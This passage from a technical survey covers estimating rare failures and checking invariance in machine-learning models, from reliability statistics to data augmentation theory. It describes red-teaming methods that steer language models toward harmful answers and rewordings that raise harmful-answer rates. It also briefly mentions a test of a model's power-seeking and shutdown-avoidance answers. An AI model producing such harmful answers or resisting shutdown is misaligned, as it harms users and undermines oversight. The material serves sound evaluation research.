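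Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what an observer should expect after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, if the observer began with no information about its failure rate. The probability that it runs for a further t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t + t₀).

So after a thousand clean hours, there is an even chance that the next thousand will also be clean. The observer would need to have already seen a billion clean hours to have an even chance of a billion more. By the same formula, a shoe company that has run 10,000 clean tests has about a 1% chance that its next million requests all succeed, even if customers phrase requests exactly as the testers did.

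An observer who starts with strong beliefs can conclude more, but the conclusion depends mostly on those beliefs. Suppose the shoe developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has no failing variants. If the developer also thinks that every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely for a flawed model, then 10,000 clean random tests raise the probability that the model is flawless to 99.99%. If the developer instead thinks that a flawed model would fail on exactly one variant, the same tests raise that probability to only 50.2%.

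Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

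Butler and Finelli themselves allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their requirement depends on how often inputs arrive in use:

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
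| 1 per day | 1.32 years |

Language models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run many tests in parallel. At a thousand queries a second, three billion tests take about 35 days. If every test passed, that would support a failure rate of at most one in a billion per request. But popular models answer billions of requests a day, so even that rate could mean several failures daily. Somebody also has to judge each answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

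### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Researchers have tried to estimate how often language models fail in rare cases without running enough tests to count the failures. Each method relies on an assumption to make up for the missing tests. They mostly study harmful answers, but the same methods apply to failures in which an irrelevant change to the input alters the answer.

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so one acceptable answer to a prompt doesn't show that the next will be acceptable. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word. When it chose words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one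 harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of the increase may come from errors by the model that judged the answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that alone would produce at least one false flag for about 63% of requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to make forecasts. They call the probability p that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, and convert it to a score

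ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, suggests that under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is roughly a straight line in ψ for high values of ψ. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extend it to much larger numbers of queries.

The numbers below are invented to show how this works. The first two rows are measurements, and the last two are forecasts that continue the same steps in ψ.

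| Riskiest share of queries | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

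The forecasts were much closer in an experiment where Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that give a model its role. They used a sample of these prompts to forecast the highest probability of the undesirable answer across a much larger set. The average error was 0.06 powers of ten, or about 15%, but this accuracy may not carry over from short multiple-choice questions to open-ended tasks.

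The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is false if an adversary adapts to the model. It also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the observed scores, which doesn't hold for a failure that appears without warning. If the shoe model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, each variant has a failure probability of exactly 0 or 1, so a clean record consists entirely of zeros and has no trend to extend.

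### Making rare answers common

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one particular request. They first build an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. To do this, they average the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, separately over harmful and harmless examples. They then add the difference between the two averages to the activations during a new run, which pushes the model towards harmful answers.

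They then draw k answers from the altered model and correct for the alteration, a technique called importance sampling. If p(y) is the original model's probability of answer y, q(y) is the altered model's, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

(1/k) × the sum of h(y) p(y)/q(y) over the k answers.

For example, suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 answers, and the altered model gives it once in ten. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as 0.001, because the original model gives that answer a thousandth as often, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would usually include no harmful ones.

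In the experiments, importance sampling with 500 to 1,000 samples matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. This comparison left out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answers, so it doesn't check the smallest estimates. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it relies on the altered model producing every important kind of harmful answer reasonably often. If it rarely produces one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample may show no sign of the problem.

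Angell and colleagues also had Grok-3, another language model, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. The rewordings generally kept the meaning but often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer. The probability rose to 19% with the most harmful rewording, which asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". As the largest of 25 values, this overstates the effect of a typical rewording, but testing only the original wording would have been badly misleading.

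They then estimated the risk for 30% of the reworded requests and used the results to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the split was random, so most original requests probably had rewordings in both parts. That makes the task easier than predicting the response to new requests.

### Estimates from a model's internals

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next token (a word or part of one). The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few to expect the target token even once. Wu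 and Hilton checked the estimates against results from 4.3 billion random inputs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that make the target token more likely. Another uses only random inputs. It records the model's final internal state for each of n inputs and splits each state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. If the parts are also independent, any first part can be combined with any second part, so n runs give n² artificial states. The 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate probabilities near one in a billion.

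The independence assumption therefore takes the place of billions of tests that were not run, much as it did for programs that vote. Two quantities can be uncorrelated overall and still reach extreme values together, and those joint extremes may produce a rare output. In the experiments, importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the combination method, and both beat ordinary sampling.

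Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods that need no failing input. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function that is infeasible to reverse. A search would not find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random immediately gives the right probability for that output. Their tests covered only inputs with independently chosen tokens and outputs of a single token.

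*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem by breaking a rare probability into a product of larger ones. A one-in-a-billion probability, for instance, can be split into nine steps of one in ten. The first step estimates what fraction of inputs exceed a certain score, the next estimates what fraction of those exceed a higher score, and so on. This works well if inputs with increasingly high scores lead to the failing ones. If all the inputs similar to a failing one have low scores, the scores can't guide the search to it. Newer papers on rare behaviour in language models include *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

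### Proven bounds on harmful answers

These methods don't prove that any particular estimate is close to the true value. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. Multiplying the model's probabilities along a path gives the probability of that answer. A search finds harmful answers and adds up their probabilities. The total leaves out any harmful answers the search misses, so it cannot exceed the true probability. Like Angell and colleagues, they use the model's internal activations to guide the search, but poor guidance only weakens the bound and doesn't make it false.

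In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three acids. They compared ordinary sampling with a tree search, allowing each to generate 1,000 tokens. At the model's standard level of randomness, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, which put an upper limit of 5.2% on the probability of one, at 95% confidence. This limit comes from a two-sided interval, so it is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, where n is the number of sampled answers, and 5.2% corresponds to about 70 answers. The tree search proved that the probability was at least four in ten million. The upper and lower limits differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

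The lower bound requires a rule that correctly identifies harmful answers, but no assumption about untested ones. A list of acids is a crude rule, because a refusal could also name an acid. Even with a perfect rule, a lower bound can prove that a model sometimes fails but not that failures are rare. That would take a guaranteed upper bound, which the tree could provide as 1 minus the total probability of the harmless answers found. For long answers, the probability is usually spread over so many possibilities that a feasible search covers only a small part of it.

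## Deciding which changes are irrelevant

The guarantees described so far all assume a collection T of irrelevant changes, which somebody has to choose. The guarantee covers less if T omits some harmless changes. If T includes a change that matters, the model must give the same answer to two inputs whose correct answers differ, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

In some problems, a proof shows which changes belong in T. The length of the shortest route between two towns doesn't depend on how a program numbers the towns, so renumbering them is irrelevant on every map. But the task has to be defined precisely, because if the program must name a route and two tie, its choice may depend on the numbers. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, break such ties by taking the lowest-numbered point, so renumbering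 could change the expected answer.

Most changes to images and text have no such rule. Tilting a handwritten 6 by 10 degrees is harmless, but 18 such tilts turn it into a 9. Changing "may" to "must" is irrelevant for a program that sorts letters by topic, but it matters for one that interprets contracts, because a tenant who may repaint a flat has different duties from one who must. Adding "I am 70" to a medical question shouldn't change the answer if the question is about a drug's brand name, but it could if the question is about the dose.

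A dictionary does not settle which word changes are irrelevant in a text. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, point out that "race" and "competition" can be synonyms, but not in a sentence about the human race. Replacing a word with its opposite can also be an irrelevant change. If somebody writes that the weather is great and we should go out and have fun, it follows that we should do something outdoors. This still follows if "great" becomes "bad", because the conclusion depends on the second half of the sentence.

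### Two opposite errors

A model can react to an irrelevant change or ignore a relevant one. Suppose a model f gives the correct answer, O(x), for an input x, and somebody changes x into x′.

- The model is too sensitive if O(x′) = O(x) but f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- The model is too invariant if O(x′) ≠ O(x) but f(x′) = f(x).

A classifier that always outputs "cat" is never too sensitive, but it is too invariant because its output stays the same even when a change turns a cat into something else. It would get a perfect score on a test that uses only irrelevant changes.

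Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much an accurate image classifier can ignore. They built a network that can run backwards to turn any final internal state into an image. The classifier uses only 1,000 numbers from that state, one for each class. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The network's error rate on ordinary photographs was 29.5%, close to that of standard networks of the time, and a similar attack worked on a conventional network.

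The researchers set no limit on the size of these changes, which makes the error easy to produce. If a classifier mistakes one particular 3 for an 8, then replacing any 8 with that 3 is a relevant change that the classifier ignores. Later experiments therefore limited the size of the change.

### Training for robustness within a fixed distance

Researchers often treat all changes to an image below a certain size as irrelevant, then train a network to keep its answer under the worst such change they can find. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) first showed that this training can make a network ignore changes that alter the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiments and explained the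 effect.

Let ε* be the distance from an image to the nearest image with a different correct label. Under simple measures of distance, some harmless variants of the image lie farther away than ε*. If training covers only distances below ε*, the network may react to those variants. If it covers distances above ε*, a network that meets the training goal must ignore at least one change that alters the correct label. So no single distance rules out both errors. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changed the image by the same distance as random noise that people could not see.

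A simple network from the 2019 paper shows how this happens. Before classifying a handwritten digit, it uses a brightness threshold to turn every pixel black or white, so small changes in brightness rarely affect its answer. But if somebody turns a 1 into a 4 by adding grey strokes that fall just short of the threshold, the network erases the strokes and classifies the image as it would the original 1.

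For the main experiments, the researchers used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They altered each test image in four steps:

1. They took the training images of other digits, and slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized them.
2. They found the resulting image closest to the test image.
3. They grouped the pixels that differed between the two images into clusters.
4. They copied only some clusters into the test image, using a generative model to judge which combination looked most like the new digit.

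Successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. A second method could alter every pixel, but by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. Tramèr and colleagues report success for 55 of 100 images with the first method, and for 37 of 100 with the second at a limit of 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand within that limit, and 88% of those alterations succeeded. The 55 is doubtful because they also report 34 images that kept their label and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 images instead of 100. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 successes, which makes the total correct.

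The 2019 paper's comparison of the robust networks with an ordinary one gave mixed results. On images altered by the first method, the ordinary network agreed with people's new labels 54% of the time, and two of the five robust networks did slightly better. Tramèr and colleagues used a different ordinary network, which agreed 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for the robust ones. More convincingly, they trained a series of networks to be robust at increasing distances and found that agreement with people fell as the distance grew.

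They also tested a network with a proof that, for 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its answer. On the 100 images that the second method altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but some of the changes it covered turned one digit into another.

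The error did not show up in ordinary test scores because MNIST digits are centred and tidy, and the test set contained few images like the altered ones. Adding small rotations and shifts during training reduced the problem, but networks trained for large distances still did worse than an ordinary network.

### Later evidence from photographs, graphs and text

The same difficulty affects photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a network that set a record by correctly classifying 73.71% of images under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. People also failed to classify many of the altered images that the network got wrong. The benchmark therefore counted some of the network's answers as errors even though the altered images no longer clearly showed the original object.

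*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that small changes computed from ordinary networks barely affected what people saw. But changes computed from robust networks, at a straight-line distance of 30, led people to report a different category about 90% of the time. A limit on distance can't separate these two kinds of change. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) concludes that a system aligned with human vision should not ignore every small change, because a line drawing laid over a photograph can be a small change and still carry meaning.

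It is harder to see whether a change matters in other kinds of data, such as graphs. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied neural networks that classify the points of a graph from each point's features and connections. They generated artificial graphs by a known random process, so they could calculate the most likely class of every point. In one setting, where points had about four connections on average, connecting a test point to three more points of the other class changed its most likely class in 47% of cases. Researchers who test robustness usually assume that such changes leave the correct class the same.

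Gosch and colleagues measured how many connections in the input they could change before a network's answer changed, and what share of this apparent robustness came after the correct answer had already changed. For one standard network the share was 30.3%, but only 11.4% under a stronger attack. They also prove that robustness need not reduce accuracy if it covers only changes that preserve the most likely class. They assume that the learner can represent the best possible classifier, and they use that classifier to decide which changes matter, so the proof gives no way to find the right set of changes when the best classifier is unknown.

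Chen and colleagues found the tradeoff in text. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and used random synonym replacements to make them more robust. The table shows how often, in per cent, an attacker could make each model err. The balanced method also trains on antonyms, and teaches the model to keep its representation of a sentence close to that of the synonym version and far from that of the antonym version.

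| Model and training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT, synonyms | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT, balanced | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa, synonyms | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 27.5 | 33.0 |

Balanced training greatly reduced the antonym errors but also removed much of the protection against synonym replacements. The figures are approximate because the researchers replaced words automatically, and some replacements will not have changed or preserved the correct answer as intended.

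Training for invariance can discard useful information even without a limit on distance. *DivIL* (2025) describes "over-invariance", in which a penalty meant to make a model rely on the same features across several sources of data also suppresses useful features.

### Testing both errors together

A paired test combines edits that should leave the answer unchanged with edits that should change it. Suppose the shoe company allows 30 days for returns, but only 14 for shoes bought in a sale. An invariance test adds "thanks" to a request and checks that the answer stays the same. The second test adds "I bought them in the sale" and checks that the answer changes to 14 days. A model that always answers "30 days" passes the first test but fails the second. A contrast set is a collection of small edits that change the correct answer.

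People or rough rules usually decide whether an edit should change the answer. Dong and Qin avoided this by using a problem in which they could prove it. The minimum spanning tree of a network is the cheapest set of connections that links all its points. If all costs differ, a connection is left out of the tree exactly when it is the most expensive one on some loop. They used three kinds of edit:

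- **Single attachment:** They joined a new piece of network to the original through one connection. This creates no loop through the original, so every original connection keeps its label as in or out of the tree.
- **Double attachment:** They joined a new piece through two connections. This creates a loop through the original, and an original connection may drop out of the tree. A separate program confirmed each case.
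- **Cost edit:** They made an unused connection cheap enough to displace one in the tree, without attaching anything.

For example, suppose the connection between A and B has weight 5. If a new point C connects to A with weight 1, A–B stays in the tree. If C also connects to B with weight 2, A–B becomes the heaviest connection in a loop and is no longer in the tree.

Dong and Qin trained a graph transformer, a relative of the neural networks behind language models, on 16-point networks. They also trained some versions on single attachments, using the correct labels, a penalty for changing the original labels, or both. The table gives percentages for 16-point networks with 16-point attachments, averaged over three training runs. A response means the model changed its prediction for a connection whose correct label had changed.

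| Training | Wrongly changed after single attachment | Response to double attachment | Response to cost edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91 | 97.6 | 99.5 |
| Labelled attachments | 0.94 | 76.9 | 99.6 |
| Labelled attachments and strong penalty | 0.56 | 68.9 | 99.5 |
| Strong penalty alone | 0.52 | 66.0 | 99.5 |

Accuracy on unedited networks hardly changed, so a tester who paired single attachments with cost edits would have concluded that the training improved invariance without making the models worse in other ways. Only the tests with double attachments showed that the models had become less responsive to attached material in general. During training, no attachment had changed an original label, so a model that ignored all attachments would have fitted those examples perfectly.

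The two answer-changing edits also differed in other ways. For instance, the double attachments used connections with unusually low weights, so the experiment does not show why only one edit revealed the loss. On networks of 64 points, accuracy and both kinds of response fell after invariance training, so the loss was visible without a special test.

This tradeoff is not inherent to the problem. Dong and Qin split each network into blocks, pieces that stay connected when any one point is removed, and ran the ordinary model on each block separately. This eliminated the wrong changes after single attachments, while the model still responded to 98.1% of double attachments and 99.5% of cost edits. The method works because the designers know that each block can be solved separately. It recovered only part of the lost response in models already trained for invariance.

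### Can a finite list of rules capture "same meaning"?

There is a good argument that nobody can write a complete list of meaning-preserving changes. Tramèr and colleagues prove a version of it for distance measures. If a distance measure always places inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels, anyone with one labelled example of each class can classify a new input perfectly by finding the nearest example. Constructing such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the task. Similarly, if a set of rules could decide whether any two requests have the same correct answer, comparing a new request with one example of each answer would solve the task.

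A finite list of rules for deciding which changes are irrelevant may exist. A computer program is a finite list of rules, so a program that answered every request correctly would provide one. If requests have a maximum length, a table could in principle list them all. The difficulty is practical. Developers train models because they can't write down the solution, and they would have to write it down to define "irrelevant" completely.

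Many applications need only a limited list of irrelevant changes that the parties agree on in advance. The shoe company and its auditor could agree that the 20 surface features never affect the deadline. Their list would omit many other harmless changes, but a guarantee for the listed changes would still be useful if each one was harmless. Checking a proposed list is also much easier than writing a complete one.

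This is a good reply, but even a short list of irrelevant changes can contain mistakes. "Any change of at most 0.4 per pixel" includes changes that turn one digit into another. A list also has to limit combinations of changes, as the repeated tilts of the 6 show. Chen and colleagues let the synonym attacker replace every word in a sentence, which produced one example where employers "have incessant to operate motor vehicles". An entry can also become wrong when the task changes. Ending a request with "thanks from Lisbon" is harmless until the company sets a different deadline for Portugal.

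## Learning an invariance from examples

Suppose the shoe company and its auditor have agreed on a list of harmless changes, and every entry is correct. The company still has to train a model on a limited number of requests. Learning theory can estimate how many training requests the company needs for the model to do well on new requests under every change on the list.

### A guarantee for a known list of changes

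Let H be the class of functions that the learner may choose from, and let T be the list of changes. Let err(h, t) be the probability that h gives a wrong answer on a randomly drawn request after the change t is applied to it. Montasser and colleagues look for a function whose highest error under any single change in T is as low as possible.

Their learning rule is simple. Collect m requests with their correct answers, and apply every change in T to each of them. For every function in H, measure the error rate under each change separately and note the highest. Then choose the function with the lowest such value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true highest error of the chosen function is within ε of the best that any function in H can achieve, provided that m is at least a constant times

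(vc(H∘T) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Here vc stands for the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of yes/no functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the class can give every possible pattern of answers. For example, one class has a function for each threshold, which answers "yes" to numbers above the threshold and "no" to the rest. For any single number, some of these functions answer "yes" and others "no". But none of them answers "yes" to the smaller of two numbers and "no" to the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. In a more flexible class, some function is more likely to fit the training data by luck, so the learner needs more examples.

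H∘T is the class of all combinations that first apply a change t from T and then a function h from H, so that the answer to x is h(t(x)). The error of h under the change t is the same as the ordinary error of this combination on unchanged requests. Standard learning theory therefore applies to H∘T. With enough requests, the measured error of every combination is within ε of its true error, all at the same time. Let ĥ be the chosen function and h* the best one in H. The rest of the proof takes three steps:

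1. The true highest error of ĥ is at most its measured highest error plus ε.
2. The measured highest error of ĥ is no greater than that of h*, because the rule picks the lowest.
3. The measured highest error of h* is at most its true highest error plus ε.

So ĥ is at most 2ε worse than h*. Starting with ε/2 instead of ε gives the theorem but takes four times as many requests.

### The cost of a longer list

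If T is finite, vc(H∘T) is at most a constant times (vc(H) + log|T|), where |T| is the number of changes. The shoe example has 1,048,576 combinations of surface features, but the base-2 logarithm of that number is only 20. Each further feature doubles the number of combinations and adds one to the logarithm.

In the simplest case, a developer already has a model and wants to measure its error to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence. For one change, a standard bound requires 738 randomly chosen requests with known answers. To measure the error under all 1,048,576 changes at once, the same bound requires 3,511 requests, less than five times as many. But the theorem limits only the number of examples, not the amount of computation. The developer would still have to run the model on every variant of every request, which takes 3.7 billion queries, or about 43 days at a thousand a second.

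A developer who knows the changes needs fewer examples, because they can produce every variant of a request without collecting more data. Montasser and colleagues point out that a learner who must gather separate data from each of k unrelated distributions needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to k.

Some changes do not increase the number of examples needed for learning. A change to an image is linear if each new pixel is a weighted sum of the old ones, as in rotations, shifts and masks. A network that begins with a linear layer computes f(Wx), where W is a matrix of weights. After a linear change M, it computes f(WMx). Since WM is also a matrix of weights, this function is already in the class of networks H. H∘T is therefore no more flexible than H, even if T contains infinitely many linear changes.

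Montasser and colleagues say that this result includes convolutional networks and transformers, the type of network behind language models. However, their proof assumes that the first layer can be any matrix. A convolutional layer has to apply the same small filter at every position, and combining it with a rotation generally gives a matrix that no such layer can represent, so the proof as written does not cover convolutional networks.

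The theorem is also a poor guide to how much data a real network needs. If a neural network computes the changes too, the combination is a deeper network whose VC dimension is at most a constant times the product of its depth, its number of weights and the logarithm of that number. For ten layers and a million weights, the product is about 138 million. Networks of that size often work well after training on far fewer examples. The theorem is more useful for comparing how much data learning requires with and without the changes.

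### A simple class that becomes hard to learn

Composing a class with a list of changes T can make it much harder to learn. Montasser and colleagues prove that a class of VC dimension 1 can then need arbitrarily many examples, if the learner has to return a member of the class.

In a small case of their construction, there are 30 requests, and the correct answer to each is "yes". For every choice of ten requests, T contains one change and H contains one function. The change turns the 30 requests into 30 new inputs that no other change produces. The function answers "no" to the changed versions of its ten requests and "yes" to everything else. There are 30,045,015 ways to choose ten requests, so there are that many changes and that many functions. The VC dimension of H is still only 1, because no pair of inputs can receive all four patterns of answers.

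Now suppose that customers send only 20 of the 30 requests, all equally often, and the learner doesn't know which 20. The function built from the ten requests that customers never send makes no errors on the other 20, whatever the change, but the learner has to find that function. After seeing ten different requests, the learner can only guess which ten of the remaining 20 never occur. On average, five of the ten guessed requests do occur, so the chosen function is wrong 25% of the time under the matching change. Larger versions of the example require correspondingly more data.

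A function that always answers "yes" would never be wrong here, but it isn't in H. A learner is called proper if it always returns a member of the class, and improper if it may return something else, such as a majority vote among several members, which is often not a member itself. The lower bound applies only to proper learners, and Montasser and colleagues leave open whether improper ones can do better in general.

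They compare this with a 2019 result by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, *VC Classes Are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. The adversary there is stronger because it sees each input before choosing the worst variant. The learner tries to minimise the share of inputs for which at least one permitted variant causes an error. Every class of finite VC dimension is learnable in this sense, but for some classes only an improper learner succeeds.

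### Limits of the guarantee

The 2024 theorem gives a statistical guarantee for each change on the list, but its error is an average over inputs. In the earlier example of 100 requests and 100 rewordings, an error of 1% may well meet the developer's target even though every request has a wording that fails. The stricter 2019 goal excludes such cases, but even when a learner meets it, a few inputs may still have a variant that fails.

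The guarantee also covers only the changes in T, which the designer has to supply. If T is infinite, training on a finite part of it may not be enough. Montasser and colleagues give an example with one input, the number 5, and changes that add 1, 2, 3 and so on. The correct answer is always "no". A learner that trains on the first hundred changes might return the function that answers "no" up to 105 and "yes" to anything higher. This function fits all the training data but is wrong under every later change. Success on the hundred training changes isn't enough to rule it out, though further structure, such as linearity, can.

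Ordinary data augmentation does not follow the learning rule in the theorem either, because it lowers the average error over the changes instead of the highest. This makes no difference if some function in H is right under every change, but otherwise it can matter a lot. Suppose one function has no errors under 99 changes and a 50% error under the last, while another has a 1% error under all 100. Augmentation selects the first function because its average error is only 0.5%, even though its highest error is 50 times that of the second.

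To minimise the highest error with a standard training method, Montasser and colleagues run the method repeatedly, and after each round they give more weight to the changes that caused the most errors. The final predictor picks one of the trained functions at random for each input. For finite T, they prove that 8 ln|T|/ε² rounds are enough. With the 20 surface features and ε = 5%, that is about 44,000 training runs, which makes the method impractical for a large model in this form.

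### When some changes on the list are too hard

A designer may not know which of the listed changes a model can handle. Minimising the highest error can then give very poor results, as Montasser and colleagues show with three functions and three changes. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Function | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| B | 1 | 49 | 49 |
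| C | 49 | 49 | 49 |

All three functions have a highest error of 49%, so the learning rule may return C, although A is clearly better. Montasser and colleagues propose a different rule, which picks the function whose measured error is at most ε under as many changes as possible. They prove that, with enough examples, if some function in H has an error of at most ε/3 under k changes, the chosen function has an error of at most 3ε under at least k changes. The designer can also weight the changes by importance.

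The measured error under each change is also close to the true error, so the designer can see which invariances the model has failed to learn. But the rule can only choose among the changes on the list, so it can't discover a harmless change that the designer forgot.

### When data augmentation helps and when it hurts

Shao and colleagues instead ask how far augmentation reduces the number of examples a learner needs. They measure error only on natural data, meaning inputs from the original distribution. Low error on this data does not imply invariance outside the support of that distribution, as their example of the upside-down cars showed.

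Augmentation helps if some function in the class is correct on the natural data and all their variants. Suppose there are 100 upright photographs and 36 rotations of each, and the class can label all 3,600 images in any way, so its VC dimension is 3,600. An augmenting learner can infer the label of all 36 rotations from one labelled photograph, so the relevant number is 100. Shao and colleagues prove that a learner who knows nothing about the changes can't achieve this reduction in general.

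Even here, augmentation may be far from the best method. In one of their constructions, the inputs are the integers from −20 to 20, excluding 0, and flipping the sign is irrelevant for every input that occurs. Each function in the class outputs 1 for exactly ten of the positive numbers and 0 for everything else. Any number that occurs must have the same correct answer as its negative. Since every function in the class outputs 0 for negative numbers, that answer is always 0. A learner that checks the variants of each new input can work this out without training data.

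An augmenting learner has to return a member of the class, and each member outputs 1 for ten positive numbers. Suppose ten positive numbers occur in practice and five of them have appeared in training. The learner must place its ten 1s among the remaining 15 positive numbers, five of which occur in practice. On average, it will give the wrong output for about a third of the numbers that occur. Augmentation applies the invariance only to training inputs, whereas the better method also applies it to the input that needs an answer.

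Augmentation can do harm when no function in the class labels all the variants correctly. Shao and colleagues describe photographs in which land birds always appear on land and water birds always on water. The class has two functions, both of which depend only on the background. One labels water backgrounds "water bird" and land backgrounds "land bird", and the other does the opposite. A single labelled photograph is enough to identify the correct one.

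Suppose the learner adds a copy of each photograph with the other background and the same label. Both functions are right about exactly half of the augmented images, so the augmented data favor neither. A learner that cannot tell which images are original will do little better than guessing on new birds, unless it has seen a large share of all the photographs. Shao and colleagues prove that the best methods in this situation must keep track of which images are original.

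The damage occurs only because the class is so small. A neural network could also represent a rule based on the shape of the bird, which fits both the originals and the copies, and augmentation would favour that rule. The example is more relevant to small models, and to changes so severe that the model cannot recognise the variants. Most of these results on augmentation assume that the changes form a group, which edits to text seldom do. Shao and colleagues call the right form of such guarantees for arbitrary changes an open question.

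### Invariances that the data show only in part

The theorems assume that the learner can apply every change to every training example. Real training data are usually less complete. A child who has seen a toy from all sides but a wardrobe only upright would still recognise the wardrobe if it fell over. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether ordinary networks can extend an invariance in this way.

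Perin and Deny rotated every image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by equal steps through a full circle. They then removed the upright images of one digit, such as 5, from the training data, leaving that digit at every other angle and the other nine digits at all angles. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on this data, and repeated the experiment with each of the ten digits as the incomplete class.

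With eight angles, all three networks were about as accurate on ordinary held-out images as on the training images. They were considerably less accurate on the missing pose, and more than 1,000 passes through the training data did not help. Accuracy on the missing pose improved gradually as Perin and Deny used more angles, and with enough angles the networks classified it correctly. There was no sudden jump that would suggest the networks had learned to ignore rotation. Adding angles also brings the nearest training images closer to the missing pose. They are 45 degrees away with eight angles and would be 10 degrees away with 36.

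Zhou and colleagues similarly found that networks did not reliably carry invariances over from large classes to small ones. The rotation experiment isolates the problem better because the incomplete class had plenty of examples and lacked only one pose.

### Why the other digits do not help

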